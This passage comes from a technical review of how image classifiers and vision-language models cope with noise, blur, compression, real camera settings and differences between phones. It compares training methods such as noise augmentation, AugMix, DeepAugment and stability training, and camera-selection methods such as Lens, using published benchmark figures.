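Fine-tuning probably helps but is not essential. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch for 120 passes through the data. But Kireev and colleagues also started from random weights, and training with half of the images noisy raised their accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 55.2% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

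The evidence is strongest for the effect of the share of clean images in training. Kireev and colleagues compared half-noisy with all-noisy training, choosing the best noise strength for each. On the same subset of ImageNet, adding noise to every image slightly lowered accuracy on the corruptions, to 46.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 80.5% with all-noisy training and 85.0% with half-noisy training. Half-noisy training also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing the average gap from 16.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

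Too few clean images may have contributed to the failure in 2018, but the networks trained on nearly all distortions were trained with some. Their training program chose among eight types of image with equal probability, and one type was the undistorted colour photograph, so about one image in eight was clean. Any images that happened to receive a distortion at zero strength were also clean.

Another comparison separates the gain on noise from the gain on everything else. Ford and colleagues had trained a network called Inception-v3 from scratch, giving each image Gaussian noise with a standard deviation drawn between 0 and 0.4. They found only a modest improvement on *ImageNet-C*. Rusak and colleagues applied their own method to the same type of network, with a fixed standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging the published results for each corruption gives these changes, in percentage points:

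| Training method | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues: from scratch, varied noise | +3.7 | +4.0 | −1.7 |
| Rusak and colleagues: fine-tuned, half clean | +19.7 | +4.9 | +0.9 |

The newer method was far better on noise, but the two methods' gains on blur, weather and digital errors were nearly the same. The overall scores therefore overstate how much the studies' results differ on whether training on Gaussian noise helps with these other corruptions.

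The loss of accuracy on clean inputs also varies more than one would expect from the ResNet-50 result. On the 100-category subset, half-noisy training lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 83.8%. Rodner and colleagues, who set random input values to zero, called the loss in their experiments dramatic.

Rodner and colleagues also fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, so fine-tuning alone does not prevent the loss. Two other differences may explain it. Every training image was missing about a tenth of its values, so the network saw no clean examples during fine-tuning. The network also had to distinguish 200 bird species, which can depend on small markings that noise easily hides.

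Most of these tests apply one kind of error at a time, but errors in use can occur together. Rodner and colleagues combined random changes in brightness (a standard deviation of 4 on a 0–255 scale) with black pixels (at a rate of 2%). An ordinary network's accuracy on birds fell from 62.6% to 48.5%. The latter accuracy was almost 12 points lower than with the brightness noise alone and more than 3 points lower than with the black pixels alone.

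### Why fog and low contrast can get worse

Training on noise did not help with every corruption. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of them, using results from Rusak and colleagues for ImageNet-C and Kireev and colleagues for CIFAR-10.

| Corruption | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, half noisy | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, all noisy | CIFAR-10, half noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
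| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 47.1 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 51.4 | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 38 | 56.6 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 79.1 | 72.0 | 82.2 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 79.3 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 88.5 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.3 |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to every training image lowered accuracy by 17 points in fog and 18 points under changed contrast. Keeping half of the images clean reduced these losses to about 10 points each and turned a loss on motion blur into a gain. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by only 2 points in fog and stayed the same under changed contrast.

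The one-weight predictor suggests a reason. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, which is like multiplying the signal X by a factor c below 1. The prediction is then w·c·X, and the average squared error is (1 − w·c)². At half contrast, a predictor trained on clean readings has a slope of 1 and an error of 0.25. Training on noise with s = 1 weakens the predictor's response to the signal by lowering the slope to 1/2, and low contrast weakens it further, giving an error of 0.56.

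Deep networks are far more complicated, but the classifier that Kireev and colleagues trained with a gradient penalty instead of noise fits this explanation. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 83.1% on foggy images and from 76.4% to 68.1% on images with changed contrast.

A traffic camera whose network has learned to handle grainy night pictures could therefore do worse in fog. If fog is likely where the camera will be used, the developer should test for it separately rather than rely on an average score.

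### Similarity between training and test corruptions

If noise training helps with JPEG compression but not with fog, it would be useful to predict which errors a given kind of training will help with. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) proposed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this depends on how similarly a network represents the training and test images.

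The first experiment was a small one on CIFAR-10. Each classifier trained on pictures made by overlaying several copies of an original, with each copy altered differently by the same type of transformation. Although none of the transformations was a blur, shifting, shearing and rotating the copies improved accuracy on pictures with motion blur, while changing their colours did not. Overlaid shifted copies look much like a blurred picture, so blur was not truly new to these networks.

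Mintun and colleagues measure the similarity in four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and use the numbers in its last hidden layer as a description of each image.
2. Apply a transformation t to 100 images and record the average change in these descriptions, f(t).
3. Average f over 100 random examples of the test corruption.
4. Compute f for 100,000 random examples of the training transformations, and find the distance from the average in step 3 to the closest one.

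The result is the "minimal sample distance":

distance = minimum over a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

Here a stands for a training transformation and c for an example of the test corruption.

The measure uses the closest training example because a few similar examples can be enough to protect against a corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the average training transformation and the average test corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

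To check the measure, they trained a classifier with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine common transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so classifiers whose training came closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. The measure worked badly for brightness, perhaps because a single brightness value varies so much from one image to another.

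#### Methods that rely on variety

If protection depends on how similar the training errors are to the test errors, training on many different transformations should make it more likely that some resemble an unknown error. Two widely used methods do this without imitating a particular sensor.

AugMix uses the same kinds of simple transformations, such as shifting, rotating and reducing the number of colour levels. It applies several in a row to copies of a picture, then blends the copies. The full version adds a loss term that penalises the network for giving different predictions for different versions of the same picture. This requires processing three times as many images.

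DeepAugment passes a picture through a second network, which normally turns one image into another, while altering the numbers inside that network. The output shows the same object but with unusual distortions that would be hard to write as a rule.

AugMix leaves out transformations that also occur in *ImageNet-C*, such as changes in contrast and brightness. Rusak and colleagues note that some overlap remains. Reducing the number of colour levels, for example, produces pictures that resemble strongly compressed JPEGs.

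#### A test with less familiar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues therefore created 30 new corruptions and built a second test from the 10 that were furthest from those in *ImageNet-C* by a related distance measure. They set the severity so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new test as on *ImageNet-C*. The selection did not depend on how well any of the special training methods performed.

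The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images. Worst-case noise is a variant of Rusak and colleagues' method that allows neighbouring pixels to have related errors.

| Training method | *ImageNet-C* | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 |
| Worst-case noise | 51.2 | 46.1 |
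| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 49.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 59.0 | 51.7 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix have almost equal gains on *ImageNet-C*, at 8.8 and 8.9 points. On the dissimilar corruptions, the gain falls to 1.1 points for Patch Gaussian but only to 5.3 for AugMix. Other research groups trained the DeepAugment and worst-case noise networks with somewhat different settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

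Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owed their accuracy mainly to more training data or a different design. Three of them did better on the new test, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

Several of the new corruptions are kinds of noise, so they show more exactly what carries over. Training on worst-case noise raised accuracy from 31.4% to 64.2% on one that scatters isolated dots over the picture. But it lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.0% on brown noise, which changes gradually across the picture, and from 28.3% to 24.5% on plasma noise, which forms cloud-like patterns. Patch Gaussian also did slightly worse than ordinary training on brown and plasma noise.

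Protection against noise that changes abruptly from pixel to pixel may therefore not extend to noise that varies smoothly. This matters for cameras, because demosaicing and denoising spread errors across neighbouring pixels. But the patterns they leave are probably much finer than the cloud-like ones in this test, so the loss of protection may not be the same.

Mintun and colleagues warn that fifteen corruptions are a very small sample of the errors a camera can make, so a developer who repeatedly adjusts a training method to suit them may learn little about other errors. They recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. They also suggest that studies may disagree on whether gains on simulated corruptions extend to real photographs because the similarity between training and test errors varies.

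### Leaving out one corruption at a time

A more systematic check is to train on all the corruptions but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each corruption. Mu and Gilmer (2019) did this in *MNIST-C* with handwritten digits and 31 corruptions, including noise, blur, rotation and lines drawn across the digit. They fine-tuned a network that had already been trained on clean digits.

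Training on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the held-out one only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When the network trained on all 31, average accuracy was 98.0%. The other 30 corruptions therefore provided only a small part of the improvement gained by including the one used in the test.

The small average gain combines large changes in both directions. Mu and Gilmer give separate results for the 15 corruptions that they chose for their public test, including these:

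| Held-out corruption | Trained on clean digits only | Trained on the other 30 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted digit | 56.3% | 87.4% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 74.0% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Changed size | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points across the 15 corruptions, but only because of a large gain on the shifted digits. On the other 14, it fell by an average of 0.6 points. Training on many corruptions can therefore make a network worse at handling one left out of training, as happened with the inverted stripe. The results for noise are less informative because the network already handled it well before the extra training.

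Rusak and colleagues later obtained a larger gain on the same public test by training with Gaussian noise alone. Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 92.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.3%. This suggests that training on more types of corruption is not necessarily better, but it does not prove that one noise is better than 30 corruptions, because their network was different and started from a lower score.

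### Noise training alongside newer methods

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) tested noise as one ingredient among several in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They added noise in patches during training, excluding every type that occurs in the tests. The tests covered both the standard corruptions and the dissimilar ones from Mintun and colleagues.

One of their comparisons nearly isolates the effect of noise. Both networks in each row below were trained with random erasing, which blanks out part of each picture, but only one was also trained with noise. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories of slightly larger ones. The figures are accuracy in per cent, first for the network trained without noise and then for the one trained with it.

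| Dataset | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.9 → 85.0 | 78.4 → 81.4 | 95.9 → 95.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 → 62.4 | 52.3 → 55.9 | 80.3 → 79.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 26.4 → 27.5 | 32.1 → 33.3 | 64.6 → 63.9 |

On both CIFAR datasets, training with noise helped about a quarter as much on dissimilar corruptions as on standard ones. On TinyImageNet, it made little difference on either. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three training runs for each network, so differences of about one point may be due to chance.

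Their own method relies mainly on varied training images. It adds photographs made by an image generator, gives some pictures the colours and textures of paintings, and applies randomly chosen simple transformations. The painted textures vary at random, which should push the network to recognise objects by their shape.

Adding noise and random erasing to this method changed the results only slightly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 92.4% on the standard corruptions and from 86.1% to 86.5% on the dissimilar ones. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell by about one point on both kinds of corruption. Noise seems to help less when the other training images are already varied.

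With longer training, the combined method reached 93.5% accuracy on the standard corruptions of CIFAR-10 and 88.4% on the dissimilar ones, compared with 71.6% and 70.5% for ordinary training. Accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 97.0% compared with 94.6%. However, restyling the pictures made each pass through the training data take more than two and a half times as long.

Training a network on a larger collection first can help more than any of these additions. Siedel and colleagues took a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that had been trained on the full ImageNet collection and fine-tuned it on TinyImageNet. Without noise or any other special augmentation, it scored 54.6% on the standard corruptions, compared with 24.6% for their main network trained from scratch. Adding simple transformations, random erasing and noise raised this to 57.7%, and their full method without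 noise reached 62.0%. TinyImageNet takes its categories from ImageNet, so the transformer had an advantage it might not have on a less familiar task.

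## Simulated corruption against a real camera

*ImageNet-C* and similar tests use software to corrupt finished image files, whereas many camera errors occur while the camera is collecting light. Accuracy on simulated corruptions may therefore poorly predict accuracy on real photographs. To compare the two, Baek and colleagues built *ImageNet-ES* (for environment and sensor), the collection of screen photographs that ResNet-50 recognised so poorly when the camera used auto exposure.

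### 202,000 photographs of a screen

The full collection uses 2,000 pictures, ten from each of 200 ImageNet categories. A camera photographed each picture with the room's two ceiling lamps on and again with them off. Each time, it took five shots on auto exposure and one at every combination of several ISO values, shutter speeds and apertures. The half of the pictures set aside for development had 64 combinations and the test half had 27, which makes 202,000 photographs in all.

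Shutter times in the test ranged from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, apertures from f/16 to f/5 and ISO values from 250 to 16,000. Together, these ranges make the brightest setting about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, before clipping. Some photographs lost the features needed to recognise the object. An average over all 27 settings therefore includes many that no photographer would choose.

### Real photographs as training data

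Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 in six ways. The training set was only the 1,000 original pictures from the development half, or five per category. All six versions used cropping, resizing and mirroring. Some added basic digital changes, such as altered colours and fewer colour levels, and some also added AugMix and DeepAugment. Three versions replaced half of the training images with real photographs from the development half, leaving out any photographs too distorted to identify.

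The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Digital changes in training | Real photographs in training | Original files | *ImageNet-C* | *ImageNet-ES* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| None | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Basic | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Basic, AugMix and DeepAugment | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

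Training with the full set of digital changes but no real photographs raised accuracy on *ImageNet-C* by 6.4 points but didn't help on real photographs, where accuracy was 0.5 points lower. Training on real photographs raised accuracy on them by 6.2 points without lowering accuracy on the original files. Adding digital changes to the real photographs reduced that gain by about a third.

Real photographs did little to help with simulated corruptions either. They changed accuracy on *ImageNet-C* by +0.8, −0.3 and +0.5 points in the three comparisons. Baek and colleagues count the two increases as evidence of a benefit, but differences this small could be due to chance.

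The training photographs came from the same camera, screen and room as the test photographs, and the settings covered a similar range. This is close to matched training, so the gain might be smaller with a different camera.

### A second result that seems to disagree

Baek and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. It averaged 61.4% over the 27 manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so here the same augmentations appear to help a great deal with real photographs.

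However, the two networks also differed in their training data. Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and the ordinary one as trained only on the standard 1,000 categories. The 11-point difference could come from the extra data, the augmentations or both.

The fine-tuning comparison avoids this problem because its six versions differ only in the images used for fine-tuning. But it may underestimate AugMix and DeepAugment, since a network may need far more than 1,000 images to benefit from these methods. The safest conclusion is that a gain on *ImageNet-C* does not guarantee one on real photographs. The experiments do not establish that digital augmentation is useless for real photographs.

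### Larger models and better settings

Models with more varied pretraining lost much less accuracy. OpenCLIP-h was pretrained on two billion captioned images and DINOv2-g on 142 million selected images. The table compares them with smaller networks, again in per cent. The "best setting" is the manual setting that gave each model its highest accuracy on the test photographs.

| Model | Parameters | Original files | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
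|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 26 million | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 26 million | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 million | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 million | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Camera settings mattered more than the choice of model. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h on auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has more than 100 times as many parameters. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the best setting recovered 48 of the 54 points lost on auto exposure, while training on real photographs gained 6 points on *ImageNet-ES*. But finding the best setting required the correct labels, which are not available when a camera is in use.

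Camera makers design auto exposure to produce pictures that look good to people, but Baek and colleagues found that such pictures are not always best for a network. Some of the photographs taken at the best settings for the network were so bright that people had trouble recognising the object.

### From a screen to printed pictures

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. With auto exposure, turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points. A flat screen also casts no shadows across the objects it shows. Baek and colleagues suggested using printed photographs or real objects instead.

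Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, followed the first suggestion. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 plastic sheets and placed them 28 centimetres from the camera. Two lamps lit them in six ways, varying in strength and direction. Under each lighting condition, they photographed every picture with the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots. The resulting collection, *ImageNet-ES-Diverse*, contains 192,000 photographs.

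Prints reflect the light in the room, as most objects do, though they are still flat. They were also much harder to recognise. With auto exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17.6% on photographs of prints, about half its score on photographs of the screen.

### Choosing the photograph that suits the network

The same study introduced *Lens*, a method that adapts the camera to the network instead of retraining the network. It has four steps:

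1. Photograph the scene at several settings.
2. Run the network on each photograph.
3. Select the photograph for which the network gives its top label the highest probability.
4. Use that label as the answer.

*Lens* needs no labels or extra training. It works only if a network tends to be more confident when it is right, as it was in the researchers' tests. Four other scores, designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, were worse than confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

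The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 12 models.

| Choice of photograph | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| One fixed setting for all models and both collections | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| *Lens* | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each model and picture | 95.4 | 77.3 |

The last row counts an answer as correct if the model recognised the object in at least one of the 27 photographs. With 27 attempts, the model can be right by luck. On the screen photographs, the figure is higher than the 90.7% that the models averaged on the original files. It is an upper limit that no method is likely to reach.

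*Lens* was far better than auto exposure on both collections, but a fixed setting achieved most of that gain on the prints. The fixed setting did worse on the screen photographs, partly because it also had to suit the prints. When the 2024 study chose the best single setting for each model on the screen photographs alone, that setting beat *Lens* by 0.9 to 4.2 points for all 11 models that appear in both studies. If the scene and lighting hardly change, calibrating the camera once with some labelled pictures may therefore work as well as choosing a setting for every scene.

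*Lens* also takes time. The researchers report 2.41 seconds for 27 photographs, but this is only the sum of the shutter times, so a camera that needs time to change its settings would be slower. Leaving out the slowest shutter speed reduces the total to 0.16 seconds. For EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on the screen photographs did not fall as a result, but accuracy on prints fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because prints are darker and need longer exposures.

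Trying out camera settings causes further problems when the scene is moving. For networks that estimate distances, *ADEPT* (2026) describes a method that uses scores from recent shots to choose the exposure and gain of the next one as the view changes. *From Cheap to Pro* (2025) avoids trial shots by using a small network to set ISO and white balance from raw data, but its goal is good-looking images rather than images suited to a particular recognition network.

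#### Combining several photographs

*Lens* may also select a misleading photograph when the network is confident but wrong. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by combining predictions from several photographs. The method makes cropped and mirrored copies of each photograph, then selects the five camera settings whose images produce values in the network's early layers closest to those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. From the predictions for these settings, it keeps the 3% with the least uncertainty and takes a vote.

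The tests used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. On photographs of the screen, plain CLIP scored 49.0% with auto-exposure and 82.5% with *Lens*. The new method scored 87.9% on the screen and 67.3% on prints. However, it used a tuned version of CLIP that scored 84.4% and 64.7% with *Lens*, so the improvement over *Lens* was about 3 points. A vote over all 27 settings came within a point of the full method on both collections, so selecting settings adds little once the camera has taken a photograph at every setting.

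Im and colleagues also tried to imitate different exposures by changing the colours and brightness of auto-exposure photographs in software, although brightening a file cannot restore detail that the sensor did not record. When they added these changes to seven existing methods for adapting a model during use, accuracy on the screen photographs fell for all seven, by 0.3 to 8.1 points.

### A re-test in another laboratory

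The advantage of *Lens* over auto exposure may depend on how the researchers photographed the prints. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographed them with a different camera under five light levels. They varied the print size and zoom, and also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for 12 models.

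| What the camera photographed | Auto exposure | *Lens* | Best setting for each model and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 pictures in *ImageNet-ES-Diverse* | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small prints, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large prints, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Four scale models | 62.5 | 51.4 | 97.9 |

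Across all the new photographs, auto exposure did slightly better than *Lens* on average, and much better on the scale models. Printing the same pictures larger raised accuracy on auto exposure by more than 25 points. An absolute score on such a collection therefore depends as much on the printing and framing as on the network.

Yuan and colleagues could not identify the cause of the disagreement. The auto-exposure photographs in *ImageNet-ES-Diverse* look darker and blurrier than theirs. The original camera may have set its exposure for the whole frame, including the bright sheet around the picture, which would have made the picture too dark. Differences in print quality, lighting and camera software could also have contributed.

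The re-test is small, and it did not repeat the screen experiment. The figure of 97.9% for the scale models is also less impressive than it looks, because the camera tried 288 settings and the researchers accepted any of 118 dog categories as correct for the dog. But Yuan and colleagues show that auto exposure is not always a poor choice for a network, so a developer should test it on the actual camera before replacing it.

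The results also offer some support for AugMix and DeepAugment. On small prints in the wide view, the augmented ResNet-50 scored 64.3% with auto exposure, while the ordinary one scored 20.0%. On large prints in the same view, the scores were 71.0% and 70.0%. The augmented network may be more accurate when a photograph has lost fine detail, though its extra pretraining data could again explain some of the difference.

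### Vision-language models on degraded images

Vision-language models, such as those behind current chatbots, answer questions about images in words. Many learn partly from web images, which often contain noise, blur and compression errors. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this is why they cope fairly well with many common corruptions. Learning from these images may have served as unintended noise training.

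The accuracy of CLIP, an early model of this type, fell from 87.6% on the original files to 49.0% on auto-exposure photographs of a screen. The tests of newer models described here used images degraded or drawn by software, so they may not predict how well these models would do with a real camera.

#### Noise, compression and blur

Moderate random noise does little harm to the newest models. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercially hosted models questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as geometric figures and physical arrangements. They then added Gaussian noise to the scenes, with standard deviations up to 40. If that is on the usual 0–255 scale, their strongest noise had less than half the standard deviation of the strongest Gaussian noise in *ImageNet-C*.

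Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.1% without noise and 64.0% with the strongest noise, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 50.8% to 49.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop, from 62.4% to 56.2%. The small drops for some weaker models mean less, because those models scored only a few points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

Compression and blur had similarly small effects in *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), which tested how well Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribes diagrams. The model transcribed 167 of 170 clean diagrams exactly, and all 170 in a repeat run. With a combination of errors meant to look like a photograph, it transcribed 160 exactly. More visible damage did not always lead to more mistakes. The model transcribed 165 diagrams exactly with mild blur and 167 with stronger blur. With JPEG compression, it transcribed 153 at quality 30 and 160 at the much lower quality of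 10.

Models from 2025 had more trouble with charts. In *Losing the Plot* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under strong motion blur and 51% under strong defocus. Gemini 2.5 Pro started at 88% accuracy and withstood JPEG compression well. ChatGPT-4o often gave confident-sounding answers even when its accuracy had dropped, which could mislead a user who relies on the model to flag a bad image. The tasks and severities differed from those in the 2026 test, so the results do not measure progress between the two generations.

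#### Distorted shapes and missing information

Changes that move or reshape details can do more harm than noise. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 openly available models from four families and found that strong resampling lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points on average. They suggest that such changes disturb the small square patches that these models divide an image into. The effect of noise varied between families, with strong shot noise lowering accuracy by 12.9 points for Gemma but only 5.1 for Qwen.

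Their study also shows that a test can fail to reveal damage to the images. When the researchers removed the images, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on one set of questions but only 11.9 on another. The models could answer many questions in the second set from the text alone or by guessing, so even severe corruption could not lower their accuracy much. Developers testing how a model handles poor images should therefore first measure its accuracy without images.

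For *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered a person at distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres in different light, and asked models whether anyone was there and what the person was doing. Accuracy depended more on how many pixels covered the person than on model size, and several small open models beat a larger commercial one. At long range and in low light, the open models did much better than YOLO11x, a conventional object detector.

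When the image contains too little information, a second sensor may help. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures, so it can still detect outlines when an ordinary photograph is nearly black or white. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Illumination Extremes with Event Streaming*, added one to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They varied the brightness of ordinary photographs in software, from one twentieth to 20 times normal. Averaged over 17 brightness levels, the share of multiple-choice questions answered fully correctly rose from 44.7% to 53.1%, and object-counting accuracy rose from 72.7% to 74.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on their own questions and answers, so the event camera may not explain all of the improvement.

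## The same object seen by different phones and wearables

An app developer usually trains one network and installs it on many phone models. Each model has its own lens, sensor and image-processing software, which the developer rarely controls. The network can therefore receive a slightly different image of the same object from each phone, even when the light and camera position are the same.

### One screen and five phones

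Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how often differences between phones change a prediction. They fixed five phones (a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and models from LG, HTC and Motorola) to a single mount facing a computer screen and hung curtains to block outside light. The screen showed 1,537 images of water bottles, beer bottles, wine bottles, purses and backpacks, and an app on each phone photographed them from five angles, producing 68,125 photographs in total. One MobileNetV2, a small classifier designed for phones, labelled all the photographs with fixed weights, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

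Accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%. But for 14 to 17% of the images, the network labeled the photo from at least one phone correctly and the photo from another incorrectly. Cidon and colleagues call this share the network's instability. An image does not count as unstable if the network mislabels every phone's photo, even if the wrong labels differ.

Average accuracy hides instability because mistakes on different images cancel out. The table shows two hypothetical networks, each tested on photographs of 100 objects, taken with two phones.

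| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both phones | 60 | 52 |
| Right on the first phone only | 0 | 8 |
| Right on the second phone only | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong on both phones | 40 | 32 |
| Accuracy on each phone | 60% | 60% |
| Instability | 0% | 16% |

With accuracies of 59% to 64% on five phones, instability could be anywhere from 5%, the gap between the best phone and the worst, to 100%. It would be about 91% if the mistakes on each phone were unrelated to those on the others, so the measured 14 to 17% means that the predictions usually agreed. Instability also depends on the number of phones, because adding one can raise it but never lower it.

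Some instability occurs even with a single phone. The Samsung took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching it, and the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". Small changes to one camera's settings have a similar effect even on much stronger models. In *SNAP* (2025), the five best models tested classified nearly 10% of near-identical scenes inconsistently. In the five-phone experiment, however, there was much less instability between photographs from the same phone than between photographs from different phones.

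The network had low confidence in most of its unstable predictions, and it was about as confident when wrong as when right. Choosing the most confident prediction, as *Lens* does, may therefore not help much with these images.

### Compression and image processing

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues changed one step at a time. For the first three comparisons in the table, they processed raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung in different ways on a computer. For the last comparison, they ran the network on five other phones using identical image files.

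| What differed | Versions compared | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality | 100, 85 and 50 | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format | JPEG, PNG, WebP and HEIF | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Image-processing software | ImageMagick and Photoshop | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system | Five phones | – | 0.64% |

The 0.64% came from two phones that decoded JPEG files differently from the other three. With PNG files the figure was zero, so the experiment gave no evidence that processors or operating systems affect the network's calculations.

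The percentages cannot be added to give a total, because an image near the boundary between two labels can change label for any of these reasons. The percentages also come from comparisons of different numbers of versions (two, three, four and five).

Cidon and colleagues conclude that differences in image processing explain most of the instability between phones, but their follow-up experiment makes this less certain. They had the iPhone and the Samsung save raw photographs and converted both sets with the same software. If processing were the main cause, this should have removed most of the instability, but instability fell by only 11.5% on average. The remaining instability may come from processing that phones apply even to "raw" files, or from differences in lenses and sensors, which the experiment did not test separately. Photoshop and ImageMagick are also only stand-ins for the software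 inside phones, and may differ from each other more than two phones do.

### Stability training

A developer cannot collect photographs from every phone on the market, so Cidon and colleagues looked for a way to make the network less sensitive to the differences. They adapted stability training, which Zheng and colleagues had introduced in 2016 for noisy images. It works as follows:

1. Take a training photograph x, here from the Samsung, with its label.
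2. Obtain a second version x′, either by altering x or by using a photograph from another phone.
3. Run the network on both.
4. Compute the ordinary classification loss L₀ from x alone.
5. Compute a stability loss L_s, which grows as the network's outputs for x and x′ move apart.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum L₀(x) + α·L_s(x, x′), where α sets the importance of stability.

In ordinary noise training, the network has to predict the label from the altered image, whereas here the altered image is used only for comparison with the original.

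The researchers tried two stability losses. One is the distance between the numbers in the network's last hidden layer for the two images. The other is the relative entropy between the two sets of predicted probabilities:

L_s = Σ P(y|x)·log[P(y|x) / P(y|x′)]

The sum runs over all labels y and is zero when the two predictions are identical. For two labels and small Gaussian noise, its average is approximately proportional to the penalty Bishop derived for noise training with cross-entropy. Stability training therefore flattens the network's response in much the same way, but the developer can set the strength of the penalty without changing the noise.

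The table gives the instability, in per cent, between Samsung and iPhone photographs after fine-tuning. The simulated distortion randomly changed hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality.

| Second version of each Samsung photograph | Hidden-layer distance | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 7.22 | 6.62 |
| Gaussian noise added | 5.12 | 4.82 |
| Simulated distortion | 5.12 | 4.52 |
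| One of 10 iPhone photographs from the same category | 4.22 | 5.72 |
| iPhone photograph of the same image | 3.91 | 6.32 |

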